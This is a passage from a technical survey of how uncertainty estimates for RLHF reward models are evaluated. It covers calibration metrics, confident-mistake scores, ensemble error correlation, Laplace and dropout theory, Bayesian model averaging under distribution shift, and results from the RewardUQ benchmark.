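The bins here group comparisons by their upper bounds. A bin with a fifth of the comparisons, an average upper bound of 80% and an observed frequency of 83% adds 0.6 points. A bin with an upper bound of 95% and a frequency of 52% adds nothing. The lower bounds need no separate calculation, because an upper bound on one response's chance of winning also sets a lower bound on the other's.

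The measure only penalizes intervals for being too narrow. An interval from 0% to 100% on every comparison has an EBCE of zero, and the interval of 5% to 95% from the two-feature example would almost always pass too. The width of the intervals also depends on a hand-picked multiplier. *RewardUQ* uses two standard deviations in each direction for small heads and dropout, and half a standard deviation for the Bayesian linear head.

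A model with no error bars can also pass. If the upper and lower bounds both equal the prediction, the EBCE is exactly half the ECE, because overestimates and underestimates are equally common once each comparison appears in both orders. The model in the table would then have an EBCE of 2.8 points. To choose hyperparameters, *RewardUQ* requires an ECE below 5 points and an EBCE below 1 point, so any model with an ECE below 2 points would meet both conditions with zero-width intervals.

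Averaging within bins hides further failures. Suppose a bin's interval runs from 65% to 75%, and the true preference probability is 90% for half its comparisons and 50% for the other half. The observed frequency is about 70%, so the bin passes even though the interval contains neither true probability.

Ratings of single responses allow a stricter test. Coverage is the share of ratings that fall inside their predicted intervals, and *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* prefers the narrower of two sets of intervals with equal coverage. This removes the advantage of very wide intervals, but coverage is still an average. If 90 of 100 responses are ordinary and ten are odd, 90% coverage could mean that the intervals cover every ordinary response and no odd one. The paper's method offers a stronger guarantee than average coverage under strong assumptions, including that the test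 responses come from the same distribution as the calibration data. The paper acknowledges that severe shift during policy optimization may make the intervals less reliable. The intervals also have to cover variation among raters, so a wide interval does not necessarily mean that the model lacks data.

### Confident and unconfident mistakes

Another approach asks whether the model is unsure when it is wrong. *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the reward intervals of the two responses do not overlap. It then counts confident true (CT), unconfident true (UT), confident false (CF) and unconfident false (UF) predictions. With T = CT + UT and F = CF + UF, its ranking score is

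RS_α = CT / (T + αF) − CF / (F + αT)

For example, a model might get 100 of 110 comparisons right, and be confident on 40 of those and not confident on the other 60. Of its 10 mistakes, it might be confident on 2 and not confident on 8.

- At α = 0, the score is 40/100 − 2/10 = 0.20.
- At α = 0.2, it is 40/102 − 2/30 = 0.33.

At α = 0, the score compares two rates of confidence and ignores accuracy. Counts of 70, 30, 5 and 5 also give 0.20, although half of that model's mistakes are confident. At α = 1, the score is the number of confident correct predictions minus the number of confident mistakes, divided by the total. *RewardUQ* points out that removing all uncertainty makes this version depend only on accuracy, and uses α = 0.2 as a compromise.

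The compromise does not fully avoid that problem. If the first model's intervals shrink to zero width, all 110 predictions become confident. The score at α = 0 falls to zero, as it should, but the score at α = 0.2 rises from 0.33 to 0.65. For an accurate model, the many correct predictions that become confident outweigh the few incorrect ones.

Whether two intervals overlap also depends on the distance between the scores, so a constant error bar can do well. If each of the 1,000 comparisons in the calibration example is given its row's average prediction, the score differences in the three rows are 0.2, 1.1 and 2.9. With an interval of ±0.5 around every score, the model is confident in the second and third rows, where it is also more often right. It gets 0.24 at α = 0 and 0.29 at α = 0.2. A constant error bar is still useless as a penalty, because it lowers every score by the same amount.

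The confident true and confident false rates are more informative when reported separately. For instance, a developer deciding whether to skip human review needs to know what fraction of confident predictions are wrong. In the example, two of 42 are wrong, or 5%, which the combined score doesn't show.

### Does the error bar grow with the error?

Error-variance correlation is the most direct test. It measures how closely the predicted variance tracks the actual error across a set of inputs, but the actual error is hard to determine.

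In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) built a simulation in which the true preference probabilities are known. They trained one reward model on a full dataset of human comparisons between summaries and used it as an oracle, treating its preference probability for each pair as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels sampled from the oracle's probabilities. For each comparison, they measured error as the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's, and uncertainty as the variance of the members' predictions. The rank correlation between error and uncertainty was at most 0.36, although the ensembles' probabilities were well calibrated on human labels.

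The same test would not have worked with human labels, because label noise limits the correlation that even perfect error bars can reach. Suppose a reward model predicts a 0.7 probability that the first response is preferred in every comparison. In half of the comparisons the true probability is 0.7 and the error bar is zero. In the rest it is 0.5 or 0.9, equally often, and the error bar is 0.2. These perfect error bars have a correlation of 1 with the true squared error. But annotators choose the first response 70% of the time in both halves, so the squared difference between label and prediction has the same distribution in both, and its correlation with the error bars is zero.

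With numerical ratings, the correlation is positive but stays low even when the error bars are correct. In the earlier example, the 90 ordinary responses have an error standard deviation of 0.5 and the ten odd ones have 3. If the error bars match these values exactly and the errors are Gaussian, the correlation between predicted variance and squared error is only about 0.54, because each response provides a single error, which may be small even when the error bar is wide. Rating noise with a standard deviation of 2 lowers the correlation to 0.31. An oracle removes the rating noise but still gives only one error per response, so correct error bars would probably have scored below 1 in Gleave and Irving's test as well.

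Measuring error against an oracle misses any mistake that the oracle shares with the ensemble. The reward models that Gleave and Irving trained on the full data agreed with annotators on only 61% to 65% of held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, depending on model size.

A rank correlation also ignores scale, so error bars a hundred times too narrow get the same result as correct ones. This matters mainly to someone who reads their width as the actual size of the likely error. The correlation over a whole test set can be high just because error bars are wide on hard prompts and narrow on easy ones, even if all responses to the same prompt have equal error bars. Such error bars would be useless for choosing among n responses to one prompt. Computing the correlation within each prompt would reveal this problem.

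### Error on the most certain half

Selective prediction applies the same idea in a more practical test. The evaluator keeps the fraction of responses with the lowest predicted uncertainty and measures the error on those. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* keeps the most certain 50% and compares predicted with actual ratings.

On HelpSteer, a dataset with helpfulness ratings, a model without uncertainty estimates had a mean squared error of 0.611 on random halves. Monte Carlo dropout had an error of 0.437 on the half it marked as most certain. R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain, rose only from 0.357 to 0.369. R² equals one minus the ratio of mean squared error to the variance of the ratings, so that variance must have been about 0.95 in the random halves and 0.69 in the selected half. Dropout had largely picked responses with less varied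 ratings, which are easier for any model to predict.

The comparison also mixes the accuracy of the predictions with the quality of the uncertainty estimates. Each method makes its own predictions, so a more accurate model can have a lower error on its selected half without ranking its uncertainty any better. A fairer baseline is the same model's error on a random half. And because the evaluation leaves out the least certain half, the result doesn't show whether the widest error bars belong to the least accurate scores. An uncertainty penalty relies on those cases, since one badly overrated response is enough to win a best-of-n selection.

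### Gold-reward curves

A simulation can also test what happens under optimization. Researchers choose a large reward model as the gold model, label comparisons with it and train a smaller proxy on those labels. They then optimize against the proxy, with and without an uncertainty penalty, and plot the gold score as optimization proceeds. If the penalty works, the gold score reaches a higher peak or falls later.

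This test covers the responses that matter most, because the gold model can score anything that optimization produces without new annotators. But it evaluates the mean score, the penalty weight k, the optimizer and the error bars together. The earlier example of 100 responses shows how much everything except the error bars can contribute.

| Selection rule | True quality of the winner |
|---|---|
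| One reward model, no penalty | 0.1 |
| One reward model, correct error bars, k = 1 | 1.7 |
| One reward model, correct error bars, k = 2 | about 2.1 |
| Average of five reward models with independent errors, no penalty | about 2.2 |

In this example, averaging five models reduces the error on the odd responses from 3 to 1.3, which helps more than a penalty with perfect error bars. A study that compared a penalized ensemble with a single model could therefore attribute the gain from averaging to the error bars. Such a study also needs to test an unpenalized ensemble and the same penalty with uninformative error bars. Yu and colleagues ran the second control by replacing the reward model's features with those of a random network.

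The results of reinforcement learning runs also depend on learning rates, the KL penalty and the length of training. *RewardUQ* leaves them out to separate the quality of the uncertainty estimates from the effects of the training algorithm.

The gold model is also a neural network and makes its own errors on unusual responses. The simulation treats the gold model's scores as the truth, so it cannot detect a policy that exploits a weakness shared by the proxy and gold models. A curve that keeps rising shows that the penalty protected against the ways the proxy differs from the gold model. How well this result applies to human judgments depends on whether the gold model judges unusual responses as people would.

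### Predicting several labels at once

Several labels that depend on the same unknown carry information about the spread of plausible probabilities, while a single label carries none. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two coins. One is fair, and the other always lands on the same side, but nobody knows which side. Both have a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. Over two tosses, the fair coin has a 25% chance of each of the four outcomes, while the other has a 50% chance of two heads and a 50% chance of two tails. Someone who wants as many heads as possible should toss the unknown coin first and stay with it if it lands heads.

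*From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) calls a prediction for one label marginal and a prediction for τ labels together joint. To compute a joint prediction from M posterior draws or ensemble members, one multiplies the label probabilities within each member before averaging over members:

P(y₁, …, y_τ) ≈ (1/M) Σ over members m of P(y₁ | x₁, θ_m) × … × P(y_τ | x_τ, θ_m)

In the earlier example, half the plausible reward functions gave a preference probability of 0.9 and the other half gave 0.1. If each function gives the same probability on a second, related comparison, the marginal prediction for each comparison is 0.5, but the predicted probability that the two labels agree is 0.82. It would be 0.5 if every reward function gave 0.5 on both comparisons, so held-out labels on pairs of related comparisons can distinguish the two cases. Comparisons don't determine the additive constant in each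 reward function, but this doesn't affect the test because the constant cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

*The Neural Testbed* applies this to artificial problems. A random neural network generates the true probabilities for points in two dimensions, and each method trains on between one and 1,000 labelled points. Because Osband and colleagues know the generating process, they can compute each method's loss relative to the true probabilities. They also know that exact Bayesian inference would have the lowest possible average loss, though they cannot carry it out. The table gives some of their results.

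| Method | ECE | Loss on one label | Loss on ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Ensemble with random prior functions | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods scored almost the same on calibration error and one-label loss. On the ten-label loss, ordinary ensembles and dropout did hardly better than a single network with no epistemic uncertainty. Adding a fixed random function to each ensemble member, which keeps the members different where data are scarce, reduced the loss by about a quarter. Langevin sampling, which draws weights from an approximate posterior by adding noise to training, did best but needed orders of magnitude more computation.

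Osband and colleagues then used the methods to choose among 1,000 actions with unknown payoffs. The ten-label loss strongly predicted how much payoff each method missed, but the one-label loss did not. This is good evidence that joint predictions matter for exploration, where an agent seeks out uncertain options to learn about them. The experiment did not test a penalty on uncertain rewards, which discourages an agent from choosing such options.

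The test weakens when inputs have many dimensions, because randomly chosen inputs are then mostly unrelated. Ten draws from a bag of 10,000 different coins contain a repeat less than 0.5% of the time, so a forecaster who treats all tosses as independent does almost as well as one who accounts for repeats. In *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022) found the same effect in logistic regression. With five or more dimensions, even tests with 10,000 random inputs could not separate the optimal forecaster from an uninformed one by a factor of two.

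Their remedy, dyadic sampling, picks two inputs at random and draws all ten test inputs from that pair. It needs two because, with only one, a forecaster that wrongly assumed every coin in the bag had the same bias would get a perfect result. Ten labels were then enough to separate the forecasters, even in high dimensions. Osband and colleagues describe the method as a heuristic and note that a forecaster could do well on pairs but badly on larger sets.

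For reward models, the natural version of this test would collect several labels for each of two comparisons. Most preference datasets have only one label per comparison, and extra labels from annotators with different values would not behave like repeated tosses of one coin. Real data also contain only one set of true preferences, so an overconfident model that happens to be right can score better than one whose uncertainty is justified. *The Neural Testbed* reduces this luck by averaging over many generated problems, but those problems are far simpler than judging text.

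### The substitutes compared

| Proxy | What it needs | What it measures | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out log-likelihood and ECE | Labelled comparisons | Quality of the predicted probability | Ignores the error bars |
| EBCE | Labelled comparisons and a chosen interval width | Whether average frequencies stay within the bounds | Very wide intervals always pass, and a well-calibrated model passes without any |
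| Confident true and false rates, RS_α | Labelled comparisons and a chosen interval width | Whether confident predictions are right | A constant error bar can do well, and for accurate models no error bar can do better still |
| Error-variance correlation | True errors, usually from an oracle | Whether uncertainty rises with error | Label noise lowers the ceiling; rank versions ignore scale |
| Selective prediction | Labels or ratings | Error on the most certain responses | Favours accurate models and easy responses, and ignores the widest error bars |
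| Gold-reward curve | A gold model and an optimization run | Performance of the whole pipeline | Mixes error bars with averaging, k and the optimizer; the gold model can be wrong |
| Joint likelihood | Several labels that depend on the same unknown | Whether the model knows which of its errors go together | Uninformative for unrelated inputs; the clearest results come from toy problems |

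## What theory predicts far from the training data

The formulas for error bars imply much about how the error bars will behave on unfamiliar responses, even without testing. Some of these implications are theorems and others follow from a few lines of algebra, but all of them rest on assumptions. The most important assumption for reward models is about the backbone, the part of the network that turns text into an embedding.

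### How the error bar grows with distance

With fixed features, the variance of a last-layer Laplace score is zᵀH⁻¹z, where z is the embedding. Doubling z quadruples the variance, whichever direction z points in. This makes the method distance-aware, meaning that its uncertainty grows as inputs move away from the training data.

*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) derives a guarantee from this growth. The paper studies binary classifiers made of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is piecewise linear, so if an input is multiplied by ever larger numbers, the output eventually grows in proportion, and the network's confidence approaches 100% for almost any starting input. Temperature scaling does not prevent this, because it only divides the output by a constant.

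A preference comparison is also a binary classification, with the score difference as the output. If the difference has mean m and standard deviation s, averaging the preference probability over this uncertainty gives approximately

P ≈ σ(m / √(1 + πs²/8))

Far from the data, m and s grow in proportion to each other, so the fraction levels off and the confidence approaches a limit below 100%. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that a Gaussian over the last layer's weights is enough to produce such a limit.

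Suppose a reward model has learned a weight of 0.5 on a response's level of detail, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A response that is 10 units more detailed than a reference scores 5 ± 2 higher, and one that is 100 units more detailed scores 50 ± 20 higher. The MAP model, which uses only the weight of 0.5, predicts preference probabilities of 99.3% and essentially 100%. Averaging over the uncertainty in the weight gives 95.8% and 98.2% instead, and the probability stays at about 98.2% as the difference in detail grows further. If the standard deviation were 2, this limit would be 60%.

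The theorem therefore keeps confidence below 100%, but confidence can still be very high. Its general bound is also loose because it uses the variance of the best-tested direction. If the weight vector has length 1 and that variance is 1/26, as in the two-feature example, the bound on confidence is 99.97%. More data shrink the variance and move the bound closer to 100%. A wider prior lowers confidence far from the training data, but Kristiadi and colleagues warn that it also makes the model underconfident near the data.

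The same proportionality weakens a penalty based on the standard deviation. In the example, subtracting one standard deviation leaves 3 for the first response and 30 for the second, so adding detail still raises the score. The ranking reverses only if the penalty exceeds 2.5 standard deviations. A variance penalty grows with the square of the distance. With β = 1, the worst-case formula of Hahami and colleagues, μ − σ²/(2β), gives 3 for the first response and −150 for the second, and it peaks at 12.5 units of detail. If embeddings can grow without limit, a variance penalty will always stop the optimization at some point, but a standard-deviation penalty may never stop it.

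The theorem about infinitely distant inputs has little relevance here because embeddings cannot grow much in practice. Most language models normalize their activations just before the final layer. If an embedding has 4,096 numbers and normalization sets their mean square to 1, its length is always 64, however strange the text. A response can then be unfamiliar only in the direction of its embedding. The error bar rises with the share of the embedding that lies along directions the training comparisons did not cover, and it reaches its maximum when that share is 100%.

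### Familiar features for unfamiliar text

Last-layer Laplace measures distance between embeddings, not between texts. If the backbone gives a strange response the same embedding as an ordinary one, both get the same score and error bar. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) calls this failure feature collapse.

Collapse is partly a by-product of good training. A classifier that ignores irrelevant differences generalizes better, and a reward model should embed two paraphrases identically. But the training comparisons show only which differences were irrelevant in the training data. If fluent, confident answers there were nearly always correct, the backbone could embed a fluent wrong answer just like a fluent correct one, because no comparison would have penalized it for doing so. No posterior over the final layer could then distinguish the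 two answers.

Optimization makes this failure more likely to matter. Training a policy on r − k·u rewards responses with high scores and narrow error bars. A bad response that shares its embedding with a good one has both. Such responses may be rare among ordinary samples, but training can make them more common because their scores are high and their uncertainty penalties are small.

The usual remedy is to constrain the backbone so that embeddings preserve distances between inputs, within limits:

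L₁ · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖z − z′‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖x − x′‖

The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper limit keeps the function smooth enough to generalize. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* combines these limits with a Gaussian process, a probabilistic model whose uncertainty depends on distances between inputs. Its method beat other single-forward-pass methods at telling photographs of objects from pictures of house numbers. Gillis and Trappenberg also place several distance-aware single-pass methods in the top tier for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

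This constraint is difficult to transfer to reward models because it has to shape the backbone, which a reward model mostly inherits from pretraining. It also requires a meaningful distance between inputs. "The treatment is safe" and "the treatment is not safe" differ by one word, while two correct proofs of a theorem may share almost no words. A backbone that preserved distances between wordings might therefore not preserve the differences that matter to annotators.

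Laplace-LoRA is partly protected from this problem because its error bar depends on the gradient g, which involves the activations in every adapted layer. Two responses with the same final embedding can therefore still have different error bars. How much the error bars differ depends on how similar the responses' activations are in the earlier layers.

### Dropout spread and the amount of data

Monte Carlo dropout on the last layer also produces error bars that grow with the length of the embedding, but they grow in the wrong directions. Suppose 10,000 comparisons have fixed the weight on one feature at 0.5, while a second feature never varied within a pair and has a weight of zero. With a dropout rate of 10%, moving 10 units along the first feature adds an error bar of 1.7, and moving the same distance along the second adds none. Last-layer Laplace with λ = 1 gives about 0.2 for the first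 and 10 for the second.

A more general objection comes from research on exploration. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) prove in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that copying every example in a dataset leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. Copying doesn't change the average loss that training minimizes, so the best weights stay the same. The random masks also stay the same, so the spread cannot change.

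If the dataset were duplicated, a Bayesian posterior would narrow, because it treats the copies as new evidence. Osband and colleagues concede that this example is "somewhat contrived", since real data bring new examples that may change the weights. But they argue that nothing in the method ties the dropout rate to the amount of data.

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) defend dropout as approximate Bayesian inference, but they had already acknowledged the problem in *Concrete Dropout*. A network with a fixed dropout rate can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking the weights it needs to fit the data. They call this a degeneracy and conclude that the rate must fall as the amount of data grows.

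They solve this by learning the rate during training. A mask that is either on or off has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a continuous value that usually lies close to 0 or 1. The training objective includes a term that pulls the rate towards 0.5, and this pull weakens as the number of examples grows. On points scattered around a straight line, the learned rates were near 0.5 in every layer with 10 examples and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. Epistemic uncertainty also fell as examples were added.

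This answers the claim that dropout can never become more certain. It does not show that the error bars are the right size, and Osband and colleagues reply that the method has no guarantee about its rate of convergence or its error relative to exact inference. It also does not help when developers set the dropout rate by hand, as in *RewardUQ*. Raising the dropout rate from 1% to 10%, the lowest and highest values used there, makes every last-layer error bar 3.3 times as wide if the weights are held fixed. Tuning k can compensate for that factor, but it cannot move the uncertainty to the untested feature.

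Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, compare dropout with a posterior that they can compute exactly. They fit a curve built from ten fixed bumps whose heights are the unknown weights. The exact posterior is a single Gaussian. Dropout keeps or deletes each weight, producing 2¹⁰ = 1,024 curves, none of which is the true one. These curves differ because weights are deleted, not because the data leave their values uncertain. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* attributes this to the masks that select which weights to delete, which dropout samples at a preset rate instead of fitting to the data.

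Le Folgoc and colleagues stress that dropout gives the true function a probability of zero, but so does any finite set of functions, including an ensemble of five reward models. *Variational Bayesian dropout pitfalls and fixes* raises a related technical objection that the usual derivation of dropout as Bayesian inference compares two distributions for which the comparison is undefined. Neither objection shows that dropout's spread is useless as an error bar. The misplaced spread in the two-feature calculation is a more serious problem for a penalty.

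### One solution or several

A neural network's posterior usually has many peaks, or modes, each corresponding to a different way of fitting the same data. A Laplace approximation covers only one of them. Gillis and Trappenberg attribute the strongest uncertainty estimates to methods that cover several modes, and find that only ensembles that vary the full network cover several.

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to draw weights for an image classifier, then plotted the posterior on the plane through three of the draws. The draws appeared to sit on three separate peaks, but the sampler had moved between them, so the peaks probably belong to one connected region with a complicated shape. A single Gaussian would miss most of such a region. Ensembles' predictions were about as close to the sampler's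 as those of a sampling method that needs less computation, and closer than those of a common Gaussian approximation that treats all weights as independent.

This argument does not apply to a Bayesian last layer. With the embedding fixed, the log posterior over the linear head is concave, so it has only one peak, and a Gaussian usually approximates it well when there are many comparisons. The missing modes are all in the backbone weights, which the method treats as known.

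For a linear head, an ensemble can be the worse of the two. Suppose that in each of 100 training pairs, one response is one unit longer and has one more citation than the other, and that annotators prefer it 73% of the time. We cannot tell from the data which feature the annotators care about. Training with a penalty on large weights gives each feature a weight of about 0.5. Now suppose a new response is one unit longer but has no extra citations.

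| Method | Score advantage of the longer response |
|---|---|
| Last-layer Laplace, λ = 1 | 0.5 ± 0.7 |
| Ensemble of heads, each pulled towards zero | 0.5 ± 0 |
| Ensemble of heads, each pulled towards its own random starting point | 0.5 ± 0.7 |

The ensemble members all reach the same answer because the problem has only one best solution. Regularizing each head towards a different random starting point restores the disagreement. Osband and colleagues prove that, for linear models with Gaussian noise, this method reproduces the exact posterior if each member also trains on labels with fresh noise. Real ensembles tend to fall between these two cases, since weak regularization and short fine-tuning let each new head keep part of its random start.

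A whole network has more than one best solution, so training an ensemble's members separately can help, but only if they reach different solutions. The members of a finetune ensemble share a starting point and may end up near the same solution.

### Errors that every member makes

Even members that reach different solutions can make the same mistake, because they share training data and often a backbone. Write the error of member k on a response as

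eₖ = c + dₖ

where c is common to all members and dₖ is independent for each. Let σ² be the variance of eₖ and ρ the correlation between the errors of two members. Then c has variance ρσ² and dₖ has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging K members reduces only the individual part:

Error variance of the mean = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

The common part shifts every score by the same amount, so it drops out when one subtracts the scores from one another. The spread therefore measures only the individual part:

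Expected spread (variance across members) = σ²(1 − ρ)

With five members and ρ = 0.8, the error variance is 0.84σ² and the expected spread is 0.20σ², so the typical error is about twice the error bar. In the table, σ² is 1.

| Correlation ρ | Error variance, K = 5 | Error variance, K = 100 | Expected spread, any K | Typical error ÷ error bar, K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.4 |
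| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 4.4 |

Adding members does not fix the error bar when their errors are highly correlated. At ρ = 0.8, going from five members to 100 lowers the error variance by less than 5% and leaves the expected spread unchanged. The extra 95 models make the estimate of the spread more precise, but the spread is still too small. At low correlations the spread is too large, because it reflects the error of a typical member and the average of independent members is more accurate than that. With five members, the error bar goes from too wide to too narrow as ρ rises past about 0.44.

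An error shared by all the models is harmless if it adds the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt, but it does damage if it varies between responses, as when every model overestimates long answers.

If ρ were the same for every response, the error bar would be too narrow by a constant factor, and tuning k would correct it. In the earlier example, the ordinary and odd responses had error standard deviations of 0.5 and 3. At ρ = 0.8, their error bars would be 0.22 and 1.34, so the odd responses would still have much larger ones. But members may make more similar errors on odd responses, where they have no comparisons to learn from and rely on what they inherited. If ρ is 0.2 on the ordinary responses and 0.98 on the odd ones, the error bars are 0.45 and 0.42. The odd responses then get a slightly smaller penalty despite having six times the error standard deviation, and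 no choice of k can fix that. Experiments on reward models are needed to find out which case is closer to the truth.

A Laplace posterior on one backbone omits the same part of the error. The full variance of a score splits in two:

Var[r] = mean over backbones of Var[r | backbone] + Var over backbones of E[r | backbone]

Last-layer Laplace estimates the variance within one backbone and leaves out the variance between backbones. Suppose half of the plausible backbones give a response a score of 2 and the other half give it −2, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. The method gives a standard deviation of 0.3 whichever backbone the developer uses, but the correct value is √(0.09 + 4), or about 2. More comparisons shrink the 0.3, but they reduce the disagreement between backbones only if they show which backbones are wrong.

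Laplace-LoRA recovers some of the missing term, because changes to the adapters also change the embedding. But it covers only small changes around one solution and assigns no uncertainty to the frozen pretrained weights. Twenty small heads on one backbone have the same limitation as last-layer Laplace, because a mistake in the embedding affects every score.

### Would the exact posterior do better?

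To test whether these failures come from approximating the posterior too crudely, Izmailov and colleagues sampled it as accurately as they could, however much computation that took. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle sliding over a surface defined by the posterior and records its position at intervals as a sample of the network's weights. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, their run took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data, for a network that was small even by 2021 standards.

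On clean test images, averaging the sampled networks gave better accuracy and log-likelihood than an ensemble of 50. It was also slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images, as measured by the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets lower confidence than a random familiar one (guessing would score 0.5).

| Unfamiliar images | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Ensemble | Mahalanobis method |
|---|---|---|---|
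| CIFAR-100, other photographs | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.882 |
| SVHN, house numbers | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.991 |

The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's features are from those of the training classes, using a formula much like the one for last-layer variance. Feature distance detected inputs as different as house numbers far better than the nearly exact posterior's confidence did. The comparison also shows that feature collapse is not inevitable.

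The results reversed on corrupted photographs, where the sampled posterior was the least accurate of the methods and, under heavy corruption, did worse than a single conventionally trained network. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains why. Under strong pixelation, the Bayesian average classified 44% of images correctly and the MAP model 69%, although the Bayesian average had been about five points more accurate on clean images.

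Their simplest example uses handwritten digits whose corner pixels are always black. Black pixels have the value zero, so the weights attached to the corner pixels don't affect any training prediction, and the posterior over those weights is identical to the prior. If noise makes those pixels nonzero at test time, the sampled networks multiply it by random weights. The noise doesn't affect the MAP model's predictions, because the prior has pulled those weights to zero.

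The random weights do not cancel in the average because the units are nonlinear. When a weight drawn from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 1 multiplies a pixel of brightness 1, the product is zero on average. After a ReLU sets negative products to zero, the average is 0.40. A pixel that has no bearing on the answer therefore shifts the Bayesian prediction.

Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same happens whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant across the training data. The weights in that direction keep their prior spread. They confirmed this on the digits by adding noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. This noise badly hurt the Bayesian average but hardly affected the MAP model. Sharpening the posterior around its most probable weights improved performance under some kinds of noise but worsened it under other corruptions.

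Ensembles and dropout avoid this failure because they stay close to MAP solutions. This protects their average prediction, but it can also remove the disagreement that would flag an unfamiliar input. If every member has learned to ignore the corner pixels, their predictions will agree on an image with bright corners as closely as on a normal one. Draws from the sampled posterior do disagree on the unfamiliar image, which correctly signals uncertainty, but that disagreement makes their average prediction worse.

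Linear models avoid the trade-off. Their random weights cancel in the average, so the average prediction equals the MAP prediction and only the error bar grows. Izmailov and colleagues give this as the reason such models are mostly unaffected. The same holds for a Bayesian last layer and for linearized Laplace-LoRA, since both are linear in their uncertain weights. These cruder approximations may therefore be more useful than exact sampling for a reward model under distribution shift.

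These studies trained small networks from scratch, mostly on images. In a reward model with adapters, setting the adapter weights to zero gives the pretrained network, so a prior centred on zero is centred on a network that handles unfamiliar text much better than a random one. Weights that the comparisons don't constrain would then vary around sensible values, and might do less damage to the average.

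Izmailov and colleagues also propose fixing this with a prior that gives little variance to first-layer weights along directions in which the training inputs barely vary. It made the Bayesian average about as robust as an ensemble on many of the tests, though it still trailed the MAP model on images with altered contrast. But a narrower prior also shrinks the error bars that signal an unfamiliar response. In the two-feature example, the untested feature has a standard deviation of 1 only because its prior does. A prior standard deviation of 0.1 would make the predictions steadier but also cut the feature's standard deviation to 0.1, removing most of the signal.

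## Tests on labelled preference data

One way to compare error bars without much compute is to train several methods on the same preferences and test them on comparisons they have not seen. This does not involve optimizing against the reward models, so it cannot measure the damage that optimization does. But it can cover many methods, datasets and model sizes, and show whether wide error bars coincide with mistakes on unfamiliar inputs.

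### Four methods on ten backbones

Researchers at ETH Zurich released *RewardUQ* in February 2026. It uses ten backbone models. Six are general-purpose Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The other four are Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which are Qwen3 models further trained on about 26 million comparisons to score responses.

| Method | Backbones | Settings tried per backbone | Half-width of the interval |
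|---|---|---|---|
| 20 small heads | 10, up to 32B | 27 | 2u |
| 8 LoRA adapters | 6, up to 4B | 9 | Not given |
| Dropout on a DPO policy | 6, up to 4B | 27 | 2u |
| Bayesian linear head | 10, up to 32B | 9 | 0.5u |

The study chose each method's settings on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-labelled comparisons with about 62,000 pairs for training and 1,000 for validation. Among the settings that met the limits on calibration error (ECE below 5 points, EBCE below 1), it chose the one with the highest ranking score, RS₀.₂. The study then trained the methods on two more datasets, with about 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, to see whether the results held. The final test was RewardBench, a benchmark of comparisons in chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

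The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the small heads beat it after training on UltraFeedback. The backbone mattered more than the method. LoRA adapters and dropout did better than the linear head and the small heads on the generic Qwen3 models, while the linear head and the small heads improved the most on the Skywork models.

The linear head and the small heads depend most on the backbone because they cannot change the embedding. However, the error bar reflects only the data used to train the head, even when the backbone's larger dataset produces a better embedding. When the linear head trains on UltraFeedback, its matrix H includes 62,000 comparisons but none of the 26 million, about 400 times as many, used to train a Skywork backbone.

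Larger backbones brought diminishing returns in the ranking score, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. As models grew, the rate of confident correct predictions rose faster than the rate of confident mistakes fell.

### Calibration on RewardBench

Calibration was mostly good, with ECE typically below 10 points and EBCE below 4. Both limits are looser than the ones used for choosing settings, so calibration could have worsened between UltraFeedback and RewardBench.

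Most of the small models' predictions were near 50%, which alone can keep the expected calibration error (ECE) low. Their more confident predictions were slightly too confident.

The clearest failure was a sharp rise in EBCE for the small heads on the generic 32-billion-parameter backbone. *RewardUQ* suggests that large models make the heads prone to overfitting. The paper describes this spike and says that EBCE "typically" stayed below 4 points, but its project page says that it did so in all configurations.

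Each score has an interval of two standard deviations around it, so the upper bounds can fail only if the 20 heads make very similar predictions that are often wrong. Adding more heads would not widen the intervals, because the heads share an embedding and labels.

### How the interval width affects the ranking

If a score's uncertainty is Gaussian, the intervals for the small heads and dropout contain the true value 95% of the time, while the linear head's narrower intervals contain it 38% of the time. *RewardUQ* fixed the multipliers used to compute these intervals and searched only over the other settings.

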